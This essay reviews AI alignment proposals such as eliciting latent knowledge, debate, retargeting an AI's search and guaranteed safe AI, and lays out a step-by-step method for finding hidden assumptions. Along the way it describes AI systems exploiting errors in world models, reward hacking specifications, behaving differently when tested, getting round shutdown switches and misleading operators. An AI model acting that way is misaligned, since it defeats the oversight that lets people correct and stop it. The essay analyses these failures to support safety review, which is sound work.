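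Soares also reviews eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, a plan in which researchers train a second component, the reporter, to reveal what the main AI knows. He doubts that the reporter would keep up with the main AI. The main AI might gain abilities by some route other than its training, as humans gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes, and it might invent concepts the reporter can't follow. If the reporter did keep up, it would itself be a very capable system that someone would have to keep honest, so researchers would again face the problem of building a truthful AI.

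Soares warns that his versions of other people's views are imaginary and probably wrong in important ways. One commenter objected that a critic should quote what researchers have published, since otherwise readers can't tell whether he is arguing with a stereotype. The complaint is fair, and the replies support it. The alignment appendix's main author replied that the paper on truthful AI had never claimed a new method for making AI truthful, only that the hard parts of doing so resemble the hard parts of aligning it. A commenter defending ELK said that it was meant as one ingredient in outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right objective. He thought the sharp left turn seemed to belong mostly to inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the objective it was given.

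The comparison with diamonds is also weaker than it looks. To show by a reduction that truthfulness is at least as hard, Soares would have to explain how someone could use a truthful AI to build a diamond-maker. He argues instead that whoever built a truthful AI would have learned how to direct a capable system at anything. That is plausible, but another commenter pointed out that a method that works by having the AI learn people's values might not help with specifying a simple goal like diamonds.

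### Christiano's reply

The most detailed answer came from Paul Christiano, one of the originators of debate, whose Alignment Research Center works on ELK. He said that researchers would update the reporter at every small step of training, so it wouldn't be a separate AI trying to decode an alien mind from outside. If they have a good reporter before a step, they only need to find a good one after it. That is a smaller problem than decoding a finished superintelligence, if it can be solved at every step.

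He also disputed that his team ignores abilities that generalise far beyond training. They write down specific ways this could happen, such as longer chains of logical deduction, a model of cause and effect that holds in new situations, or learning by trial and error after deployment. Then they check whether a proposed method would still work and add any gap they find to their list of problems. He thinks some of these cases are real problems, but none looks fatal. He asked for a specific example of what an AI might be thinking that would defeat the reporter, and suspected that the argument for a sharp left turn has "fatal holes" hidden by its vagueness.

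Christiano compared the dispute to one between a cryptographer trying to stop a known attack and a sceptic who tells her the real difficulty is that security is hard. He argued that if there is a deeper pattern behind the known attacks, the sceptic should be able to show it in a particular case.

Wentworth objected that sometimes the hard part is finding a faithful concrete version of the problem, in which case anyone who works only on concrete versions will miss it. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant only a specific story about how a particular approach fails, which need not be formal. The next comment in the thread mostly accepts this.

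Christiano sets a good standard for critics. Someone who claims that a component is as hard to supply as the original goal should be able to describe a case in which it fails. His optimism about the cases his team has examined deserves less weight, because the same people propose the methods and devise the tests. By contrast, many cryptographers could have read Lindell's proof during the nine years before anyone published the attack.

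### Is retargeting the search a true reduction?

Soares also named an approach that he thought did attack the hard part, even though he expected it to fail. This was Wentworth's research on whether different minds arrive at the same concepts because the world itself favours them, an idea known as natural abstraction. In 2022 Wentworth described how to use such concepts. He started from a pattern that, by his account, another researcher had pointed out to him: people describe a complicated proposal, then add that it would work much better with excellent interpretability tools, which are tools for reading an AI's internal workings. With tools that good, he argued, people could skip the complicated proposals and do three things:

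1. Find the AI's internal concept of whatever they want it to aim for, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the part of the AI that searches for ways to achieve goals.
3. Set that search on that concept.

Wentworth calls this a "true reduction" because it removes the inner alignment problem entirely and leaves outer alignment, the choice of target. He acknowledges that the proposal also assumes that the tools exist, that the AI contains a general search whose goal can be changed, and that a concept inside the AI matches the human one.

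Commenters' biggest doubt was whether such a search exists. One noted that a computer that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, and the result then depends mostly on how the AI came up with them. If that process is still tuned to the old goal, changing the goal at the end may achieve little. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, whose rules of thumb for winning at chess wouldn't help it keep as many pawns as possible.

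Wentworth answered that some shortcuts work for many goals. Someone lost in a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide, wherever the exit is. People also switch goals all the time. Among many other jobs, a colleague of his had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. The commenter who had brought up the number of plans came to accept that a trained AI could be built this way, but still expected real ones to be more specialised.

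Here is how the proposal does on the five criteria:

| Criterion | Finding the search and the concept | Choosing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes, if the AI has a separate search. Otherwise there is nothing to find. | Only if a modest target, such as following the user's intentions, is enough |
| Better studied | Partly, through research on interpretability | Long studied, with little agreement |
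| Testable in advance | Yes. Researchers can change the goal of a small model and see what it does. | Only in situations that people can judge |
| Replaceable | Yes, as long as people can still retrain the AI | Not once a superintelligence is acting on the wrong target |
| Less exposed | No. The search will favour plans for which the concept is wrong in a useful direction. | No, for the same reason |

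Wentworth says the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target would mean "game over". So it is fair to call his method a "true reduction" of inner alignment, if AIs turn out to contain the search and the concept. Calling it a true reduction of alignment as a whole would overstate it, and he doesn't claim that.

But he may be too critical of the complicated proposals. Retargeting needs tools good enough to find and rewrite a goal, while debate, as a commenter pointed out, can use much weaker ones. A debater gives the judge useful information even by showing only that the concept of pathogens is active in the opponent's network.

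### Splitting a problem

The best argument for tolerating moved difficulties is that people solve most hard problems by splitting them up. Cryptographers have based many schemes on a few well-studied problems, so each designer doesn't have to establish security from nothing. Kerckhoffs stated his principle before anyone had AES, and a critic who insisted on a complete solution would have rejected a principle that later designers needed. Alignment researchers may likewise need to work separately on a reporter, a stability condition or a shutdown module before they can see how to put them together.

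But everyone may treat the hardest part as someone else's job. Interpretability is a clear example. Wentworth complained that proposal after proposal assumes excellent interpretability tools, while Soares observed in the same year that interpretability researchers seemed to be aiming for something much more modest. Both groups could meet their own targets without anyone building the tools that the proposals need. Another example is the alignment appendix to the paper on truthful AI, which presents truthfulness as a possible route to alignment but also says that work on truthfulness will probably benefit from many of the solutions that alignment itself needs.

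Suppose a plan needs five parts. Four teams each have a 95% chance of delivering theirs, and nobody is working on the fifth, which has a 5% chance of being solved anyway. The plan has about a 4% chance of working, yet every team's progress report will be encouraging. If all five parts had a 95% chance, the plan would have a 77% chance of working.

Soares doesn't object to division of labour as such. He writes that he would be more hopeful if 200 people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches, each of which would clearly solve the problem if it succeeded, even if he doubted every one of them. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. One success would be enough because the approaches are alternatives. But when a plan needs all of its parts, adding another part that might fail lowers its chance of success.

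### Where the two sides agree

Soares and Christiano both count it as progress when a proposal leaves a smaller problem. Soares thinks that deference to human operators is plausibly a much easier target than all of human values, and Christiano tries to identify the step of a plan that is most likely to fail and work on that. They also agree that a method has to keep working as the AI becomes more capable, which covers much of what exposure is about. Neither can rely much on how well studied a problem is, because no problem in alignment has a record like factoring's.

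Christiano and Soares disagree about how much testing can show. Suppose a reporter stays accurate through every change in an AI's thinking that researchers can devise. Christiano would count this as relevant evidence that it will keep working. Soares doesn't expect to learn much in advance beyond what people already know, so he would still consider it an open question whether the reporter will stay accurate through the one change that worries him.

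## How can a reviewer find the moved difficulty before a proposal is adopted?

Outside AI, RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which summarises a book by James Dewar, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. The book sets out five steps. Planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. They then choose signposts (signs that an assumption is starting to fail), shaping actions that help to keep it true, and hedging actions in case it fails anyway. Dewar (2009), in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, calls testing and improving existing plans a relatively narrow niche for the method.

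A reviewer of an alignment proposal also starts from a finished plan, but must consider that the AI itself might make an assumption fail. The procedure below adapts Dewar's method and borrows from two methods that alignment researchers developed.

1. Rewrite the claim as "if A1 to An, then D", where D is the desideratum.
2. List everything the proposal takes as given, and who has to supply it.
3. Replace each item with a plausible wrong version and work out D again.
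4. Ask whether someone able to supply the item would still need the proposal.
5. Ask whether the AI's own optimisation presses on the item.
6. Compare the difficulty before and after.
7. Record the answers in a table that travels with the proposal.

Guaranteed safe AI is a good proposal to try this on, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) states most of its assumptions and critics have attacked several of them. The paper uses the name for a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

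"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day. It also notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that engineers with better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

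One example from the proposal is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification requires the AI to reject any sequence that could be used to harm people, and the AI must verify that the risk from each sequence it accepts is below a conservative limit.

### Step 1: Rewrite the claim

For the DNA screener, the full claim is roughly this. If

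- A1: the world model covers every way in which a sequence could do harm, and errs only on the side of caution,
- A2: the specification rules out everything that people would count as unacceptable harm,
- A3: the verifier accepts only valid proofs, and
- A4: the machine in the laboratory is the one that the proof describes, and no order bypasses it,

then D: the risk of unacceptable harm from any sequence that the machine makes is below the proved limit.

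The proof needs only A3, but it establishes a limit only inside the model. Applying that limit to the real world requires the other three assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues state in their definition that the guarantee holds "with respect to the world model", but this qualification is easy to forget once people start calling a system "guaranteed safe".

Rewriting the claim can also show that people are arguing about two different claims. Elsewhere in the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens as one of the easy early targets. That claim requires a list of sequences and a way to compare each order with it. The broader claim, that the machine makes nothing harmful, requires a theory of what harms people. A reviewer should apply the remaining steps to each claim separately.

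Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has developed standard questions that help to break a claim into the right parts. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) applies the same four to each proposal. Would people like a model that really pursued the objective it was trained on? What ensures that training produces such a model? Is the training process competitive with other ways of building advanced AI? Could the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do? Hubinger later reorganised these questions into "training stories". As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) summarises them, a story has a training goal (the model people want) and a training rationale (how they expect to get it). Either half can also fail on competitiveness, if the rationale is much harder to carry out than the alternatives or the resulting model is too weak to compete with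 them.

Guaranteed safe AI does well on the second question. It makes no assumption about the main AI's training or goals, because the verifier checks the system or its output whatever those are. If A1 to A4 hold, even a scheming AI can't get a harmful sequence past the check. Most other proposals do rely on an assumption about the AI's training or goals, and it is one of the hardest to support.

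The questions about competitiveness reveal a fifth assumption (A5), that developers will put their powerful systems behind such a verifier. The proposal needs A5 because it is meant to make advanced AI in general less dangerous, not just one DNA machine. The paper acknowledges that technical solutions aren't enough unless people adopt them worldwide.

This step misleads if the reviewer states the assumptions too strongly. "The world model must describe the whole world" would make the proposal absurd, but Dalrymple and colleagues say the necessary level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will be used. The reviewer should therefore show the rewritten claim to the proposal's author and confirm that they agree with it before continuing the review.

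### Step 2: List what is taken as given, and who supplies it

Dalrymple and colleagues make this step easier by ranking the possible versions of each component by how much safety it would give. World models range from none, through a simulator that nobody can inspect, to a model formally verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a pool of human judges to a complete encoding of everything that people might want in any context. That complete encoding would be equivalent to the correct reward function. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require it, and they suggest starting with rules for limited properties.

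A reviewer who asks who will supply each item will find components that the three headings don't mention. According to the paper, even a perfect model of physics couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells, which somebody has to collect. A self-driving car can't just switch itself off when its world model proves wrong, so somebody has to build a trustworthy backup that brings it to a safe stop. The specification is supposed to reflect the level of risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, but no institution yet determines that level for AI systems.

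Another AI supplies some of the items. Under the proposal, language models could write much of the world model as readable programs, and AI systems could do most of the work of finding proofs. The proofs are easier to trust, because a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof that took enormous effort to find. No such checker exists for a world model, and a language model could write readable code that describes a disease incorrectly.

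A reviewer could extend the list of assumptions indefinitely, since every proposal also assumes that arithmetic works and the electricity stays on. Dewar shortens the list by asking which assumptions are load-bearing. A newsletter article on his method, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, counts an assumption as important if its negation would significantly change the plan. The number of assumptions listed is a poor guide to a proposal's quality, because a proposal that lists 12 will look worse than one that lists three, even when both depend on the same 12.

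### Step 3: Put in a plausible wrong version

In this step, the reviewer keeps the theorem unchanged, introduces an error into one of its inputs, and checks how much of D remains. Carey's sign error, which left a robot sure that its human wanted the risky option, is an example.

Suppose the DNA screener's world model considers each order separately, and a customer orders two harmless fragments a month apart and joins them into a dangerous virus. Or suppose the specification is a list of known pathogens, and somebody designs a new one. In each case, both proofs are valid but D is false. A faulty machine can also defeat the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

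Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) made this step into a game in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. A builder proposes a training method, a breaker describes a specific way it could fail, and the builder tries to repair it. In ARC's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people train a reporter to tell them whether the diamond is still there. The breaker points out that the reporter could learn to give the answer a human would give after watching the camera footage. If a thief then fooled the camera with a picture of the diamond, the reporter would report that the diamond was still there. The breaker doesn't have to show that this failure is likely, only that the method gives no reason to rule it out.

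That standard helps improve a method, because each story gives the builder something definite to fix. To decide whether to adopt the method, a reviewer also has to estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, since a breaker can always think of some way for a proposal to fail.

#### The arithmetic of a possibly wrong model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to combine such estimates with a calculated risk. They point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability "given that their argument is watertight". The theory, the model or the arithmetic might be wrong. The total risk is therefore

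P(harm) = P(harm if the model is right) × P(right) + P(harm if the model is wrong) × P(wrong)

Suppose a verifier proves that the risk of harm is at most one in a million. The world model has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters, and in that case the risk of harm is 10%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00100099

or about one in a thousand, which is 1,000 times the proved figure. The table changes one number at a time.

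| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 999 |
| The verifier proves one in a billion instead of one in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| The chance that the model is wrong falls from 1% to 0.1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| An independent monitor catches 90% of model errors before they do harm | 1 in 9,900 |
| A wrong model leads to harm every time, not 10% of the time | 1 in 100 |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger barely reduces the total risk to people, whereas checking the model ten times as well reduces it nearly tenfold. The chance that the model is wrong must be less than about one in 11,000 for the total risk to fall below one in 100,000.

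Dalrymple and colleagues include a similar calculation in a footnote. If the world model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system with a valid proof has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ probability of meeting its specification in the real world for n steps. With ε at 0.1%, this minimum is 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand. The actual probability may be higher, because a modelling error doesn't always cause a violation.

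The paper also suggests approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but it lowers the long-run risk only if somebody improves the model between periods, because a hundred periods of ten steps with the same model still give 37%.

#### Where the 1% and the 10% come from

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the reasoning of Ord and colleagues to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. It suggests allowing for roughly a 1% or 10% chance that the safety assessment is wrong. Nobody has measured either figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers can't avoid such rough numbers because doing nothing is also a choice, even though the numbers are often contested and come from experts' qualitative judgements.

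Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure. If the chance of a wrong model is between 0.1% and 10%, and the chance of harm in that case is between 1% and 50%, the total risk is between about one in 90,000 and one in 20. The reviewer therefore can't claim to know that the risk is one in a thousand. But even the lowest figure is 11 times the proved risk, so the reviewer can say with some confidence that the proof doesn't determine the risk.

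Breaking one component at a time can make a proposal look safer than it is. The monitor in the table reduces the risk only if its errors are independent of the model's. Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor that checks, while the system is running, for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If the monitor compares the model's predictions with sensor readings, it won't detect harm that the model doesn't represent and the sensors don't measure. A customer who joins two fragments at home produces no unexpected reading in the laboratory, so the risk for this failure stays at one in 999.

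### Step 4: Would someone who had the item still need the proposal?

Suppose a laboratory had a model that could predict whether any given DNA sequence could harm people. The laboratory could run each order through the model and refuse the dangerous ones. A formal proof would still help by ruling out errors in the software around the model. But nearly all of the safety would come from the model, so the broad claim about DNA fails this test.

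ARIA, the British government's research funding agency, runs a programme based on guaranteed safe AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a first demonstration. The firewall passes this test because someone can know which connections it should allow and still make mistakes in the thousands of lines of code that implement it. Proving that the code meets the specification therefore solves a problem that writing the specification doesn't.

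Human behaviour is a harder case. Many specifications need a world model that includes people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can make one that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model "would constitute an AGI system", meaning an AI with general abilities like a human's. Whoever had that model would still need the proposal to make it safe, but the proposal would be circular, because people would have to trust one very capable AI to check another.

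The proposal avoids predicting what people will do. The world model gives a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for every one of them. Suppose a pedestrian is 12 metres from a self-driving car's path and can move at up to 3 metres per second. She needs at least four seconds to reach the path. If the car can always stop or pass within that time, it won't hit her, whatever she decides to do.

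This works well when the set of possible behaviours is narrow, but it helps much less with a chatbot. If a reader in the model can do anything after reading a message, then any message could lead to harm, and the verifier has to reject them all. To let useful messages through, the designer has to specify which reactions are realistic, which again requires a model of people.

This step raises a false alarm when the item can feasibly be supplied once but not repeatedly. A committee of biologists might need a year to decide whether one family of sequences is dangerous. That is too slow for a screening service, but a verifier could apply the committee's decision to every later order. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that testing has to start again with each new AI, whereas specifications and verification methods can be reused, so later systems take less work to check.

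### Step 5: Does the AI's optimisation press on it?

The estimates in step 3 assume that the planner runs into the world model's errors only by chance, but a capable planner may find them. Suppose one in a million of the plans that pass the verifier exploits an error in the world model. A planner that chose among the passing plans at random would almost never pick a harmful one. But if the harmful plans score best on the planner's own objective, it will pick one nearly every time. The 10% in the calculation then becomes nearly 100%, and the total risk rises from one in a thousand to about one in 100, even though neither the proof nor the world model has changed.

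Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may fail once a system optimises for it, so a specification may have to be highly accurate. As a partial remedy, they require that it be possible to satisfy a specification completely. An AI that has to keep measured risk below a limit gains nothing under the specification by reducing it further, whereas an AI that maximises a reward always gains by going further. This removes one incentive to exploit the proxy, but the AI's main task may still favour plans that only just pass, or that pass because of an error.

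The three components differ a lot here. David Dalrymple told ARIA that the small program that checks proofs is much harder for an AI to "reward hack" than ordinary tests, since the AI has to prove its code correct in all cases, not just the tested ones. The remaining opportunities for reward hacking are therefore mainly in whatever the proof takes as given. Nora Ammann, who runs the programme, identifies this moved difficulty in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people need to understand and audit these most carefully of all.

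A reviewer should also ask about any AI that supplies a component. If one AI writes the world model and another plans inside it, errors in the model help the planner, and copies of the same AI might make errors that help each other. Ammann lists as an open question how much AI can help people with this work, which depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. She also asks whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. So guaranteed safe AI avoids an assumption about the planner's goals, but it partly needs that assumption for the AI that builds the tools.

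Some AIs don't warrant worst-case assumptions, though. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proof-finding agent that would train only on mathematics and computer science and could act only by adding facts to a formal library. It would have little information about the outside world that it could use to exploit anything. Human attackers are often the more immediate source of pressure, and the same question applies to them.

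### Step 6: Compare the difficulty before and after

Once reviewers know which components matter and how each could fail, they can judge whether supplying those components is easier than solving the original problem. This depends on how large the components are, how well people have studied them, whether anyone can test them in advance or replace them later, and how exposed they are to the AI's optimisation. For guaranteed safe AI, the answer differs greatly between applications.

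| Application | Specification | World model | Compared with the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Which connections to allow | The inputs, and what an attacker can do | Much easier |
| DNA machine that refuses listed pathogens | A list and a rule for comparing sequences | Mostly the machine itself | Much easier, but covers only part of the danger |
| Self-driving car | Traffic rules and a ban on collisions | Vehicles, roads, weather and sensors | Easier on known roads, with gaps for unusual events |
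| DNA machine that makes nothing harmful | A definition of harm to health | How any sequence could affect a human body | About as hard |
| Chatbot that never gives harmful advice | A definition of harm in general | What readers do with the advice | About as hard |

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have focused on claims like those in the last two rows. They argue that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world, that nobody can measure the starting state of a human body in enough detail, and that no engineered system in physical use today comes with such a guarantee. Biology is their best example, because in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple bacterium. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the biology required for a proof about DNA to "a thousand years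 of progress in microbiology".

Some of this criticism sets too high a standard. Predicting whether a virus is dangerous doesn't always require simulating a body cell by cell, because biologists can learn a lot by comparing it with known viruses. A model can also err on the side of caution and reject many harmless sequences. A machine that makes only sequences from an approved list needs no theory of disease, though it would be useless for designing new medicines. But the critics are right that nobody knows how to supply a world model that would let a machine accept useful new sequences and never a harmful one.

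Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex, and gave three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This is correct for uncertainty that someone thought to include, but it doesn't help with the customer who joins two fragments if nobody considered that possibility.

The second reply is that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs an accurate model of only one plan that works, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every plan that might do harm. The AI's model might also be unreadable, in which case people couldn't audit it.

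The third reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing because it seems to assume less. Testers assume, often without writing it down, that a system will behave in use as it did in the tests. But the reply doesn't show that the assumptions behind a proof are easier to satisfy, which is what the reviewer is checking at this step.

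Dalrymple and colleagues make a better argument by comparison with chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. They suggest that building a readable model of an AI's surroundings may likewise be much easier than understanding the AI. If so, moving the difficulty from the AI to the world model would be real progress. They call this an empirical question that may have different answers in different fields. The table suggests the same, since firewalls have short, known rules like those of chess, while the human body does not.

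### Step 7: Write it down where people will see it

A review kept in a separate document soon becomes disconnected from the proposal. The reviewer can prevent this by writing a short table for the authors to include whenever they present the work. Here is one for the broad claim about DNA, with a column for Dewar's signposts.

| Given component | Who supplies it | Plausible wrong version | Does the AI press on it? | Difficulty | Signpost |
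|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Biologists and AI systems | Treats orders separately, so misses combined fragments | Yes, if the AI designs sequences | About as hard as the original problem | A harmful sequence that the model rates as safe |
| Specification | Regulators, after public debate | Covers known pathogens only | Yes | Hard, but easier for a narrow definition of harm | Experts disagree with its verdicts |
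| Verifier | Software engineers | Accepts an invalid proof | Yes, but a small checker limits this | Much easier | Two independent checkers disagree |
| Match between proof and machine | Manufacturers and inspectors | A modified or faulty machine | Possibly, through its hardware | Easier, with regular inspection | Signs of tampering |
| Adoption | Laboratories and governments | Customers go to an unverified supplier | No, but human attackers do | Political | Unverified machines on sale |

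Proofs in pure mathematics don't need the fourth row. A buyer can check that a proof is valid without learning whether it describes the actual machine. Ammann accepts this as an open problem. She writes that someone who didn't produce a verification needs good reason to trust that it applies to the system in question.

A completed cell in the table is not evidence. The entry "Regulators, after public debate" means that regulators ought to write the specification, but a hurried reader may think they have agreed to. The table should also include a date and the version of the proposal it describes, because a signpost is useful only if somebody checks it and changes the plan.

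### The assumption that failed first

ARIA's programme changed a lot in two years. When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". That consensus is the fifth assumption from step 1, about adoption.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped a planned funding round for teams that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, including in tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and that he now expected general models to acquire many of the skills the specialised systems would have needed. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to tools for modelling and verification.

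ARIA later dropped a second planned call, for applications that combine software with physical equipment. It explains on the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper for some systems reduces the overall risk much less if anyone can get an equally dangerous system without one. By May 2026 Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, thought a timely international consensus on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

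ARIA describes the programme as backed by £59 million, and it is due to finish at the end of 2027. The programme is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In August 2026 ARIA was also reviewing new applications each quarter and expected to fund a small number. The earlier projects on physical applications are continuing to their scheduled end. In one of them, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described, which gives some idea of how much work a world model takes even for an ordinary business.

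ARIA has moved towards the applications whose specifications are easiest to write. It says it did so because AI progressed faster than it expected and cybersecurity became more urgent. It doesn't say that modelling the physical world proved too hard, and Ammann still wants to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices. The change is therefore better evidence about A5 than about A1. A reviewer who looked only at the world model, the specification and the verifier would have missed the assumption that failed first, because it wasn't part of the mathematics.

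### False alarms

The procedure is good at finding weaknesses, so a careless reviewer can use it to reject almost anything, especially partial results. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that verified sensors, remote off switches and hardware that works only in a permitted location may all be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals aren't. Each of these may pass a review of the claim it actually makes, even though it fails as a way to make advanced AI safe.

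There is good evidence that such partial results are worth having. According to Ammann, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, put formally verified components into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attack by professional testers. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. This critic and the programme's supporters therefore want much the same thing on firewalls.

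Another false alarm comes from treating every conceivable failure as a reason to stop. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, a large enough claimed disaster would prohibit almost anything. It answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true of AI as a whole, but not of every failure a breaker invents for one component. A reviewer who can't say why a failure is more than barely possible should record it as a question for the authors, not a finding.

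A component that a proposal needs may be easier to supply than the original problem is to solve, even if nobody has supplied it yet. Nobody had proved that a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel meets its specification until 2009, when a team did so for seL4, a kernel that its designers had deliberately kept small. To conclude that the missing component is as hard as the original problem, a reviewer needs an argument, such as a demonstration that anyone with the component could solve the original problem directly.

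### Reporting a finding

Reviewers overstate their findings mostly by leaving out which claim they tested. "Guaranteed safe AI doesn't work, because nobody can model the world" would be false of firewalls, and its authors could dismiss it with one example. A report on the DNA screener could instead read as follows:

The claim that this machine makes no harmful sequence depends on a world model that predicts harm from any sequence. We know of no method for building such a model, and anyone who had one could use it to screen orders without the rest of the proposal. We judge that the model has between a 0.1% and a 10% chance of being wrong, so we estimate a total risk well above the proved limit. The narrower claim, that the machine refuses sequences on a published list, doesn't depend on this model. We would change our view if the model correctly classified harmful sequences that its builders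 had never seen, including ones that experts designed to fool it.

With this wording, the authors can see what to fix and a regulator can see which claim is still safe to rely on. The authors can also correct the reviewer. If they show that the model errs only towards caution, or that the machine will handle only sequences from an approved list, the finding no longer applies and the reviewer should withdraw it.

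## Do the reviews now in use find such difficulties?

The only review most alignment proposals get is from other researchers, who read them online and argue about them. This has shown, sometimes within weeks, that several of the best-known proposals moved a difficulty instead of removing it. Aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries use a more formal kind of review, the safety case. AI developers are starting to adopt it, although its record elsewhere is mixed.

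### How long it took

| Proposal | First published | Who showed the difficulty, and when | What the authors had already disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction term for shutdown | 2015 | Soares and colleagues, in the same paper | Both failures of the formula |
| Off-switch game | November 2016 | Carey, September 2017 | The robot's deference depends on its uncertainty and on a competent human |
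| Debate | 2018 | Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question |
| Prover-estimator debate | June 2025 | The authors, at once (stability); a commenter, by September 2025 (shared knowledge) | The need for stable arguments |
| Ranked scores | July 2025 | Nayebi, in the first abstract | The risk moves into the quality of evaluation |

In every row, the authors had disclosed at least part of the difficulty themselves. Showing how much the assumption mattered usually took longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned in 2016 that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, and ten months later Carey described one that treats every order to stop as a mistake. Irving and colleagues said in 2018 that debate depends on lies being easy to refute. Two years later, Barnes and Christiano reported arguments that neither side could refute. Christiano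 was an author of both papers, so one of debate's inventors helped find the problem by testing the idea.

Carey was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose 2015 corrigibility paper had already listed conditions that the off-switch game could be tested against. MIRI's announcement of his work, *New paper*, quotes his reason for expecting such errors in practice. A robot is guaranteed to stay correctable only if it is uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. Nobody can compute over all possible worlds and values, so designers will use approximations, which can leave out a possibility that matters.

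Authors are poorly placed to notice an assumption they have worked with for years. Under the June 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, the commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw in her argument is and Bob doesn't. The protocol requires Alice and Bob to have similar knowledge, and the paper's mathematics included this requirement as a set of functions that both could call. But Irving conceded that he and his colleagues had failed to state it explicitly, because they had been "intentionally living in" that setting for years.

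Researchers who later joined the project found an error in the paper's main theorem that none of the 17 comments on the post mentions. Checking a proof is a separate task from looking for its assumptions, so a proposal that has had one kind of review may still need the other.

These five proposals are a small and biased sample. They are well documented because somebody found the difficulty, whereas a proposal whose difficulty nobody has found still looks like a success. We therefore can't use the table to estimate what share of moved difficulties reviewers find. The table also covers only published work, which anyone could criticise without worrying about a launch date.

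Even a candid paper can leave out a difficulty. The 2015 corrigibility paper, for example, contains no warning about the definition of a button press.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case breaks down the claim that a whole system is acceptably safe into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. A *defeater* is a stated reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

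Suppose the claim is that operators can stop an AI agent whenever they want, and engineers report that it obeyed all 500 of their test orders to shut down. If the agent failed to obey 0.6% of such orders, 500 tests would reveal at least one failure about 95% of the time. Its true failure rate is therefore probably lower than 0.6%, at least in conditions like those of the tests.

One defeater is that the agent may recognise tests and behave differently in them. Another is that it may be able to reach its goal without going through the switch, as Carey's robot did. A third is that it may mislead the operators so that they never give the order. Five hundred more tests of the same kind wouldn't answer any of these. The author has to find different evidence, change the system, or show reviewers that the defeater is unresolved.

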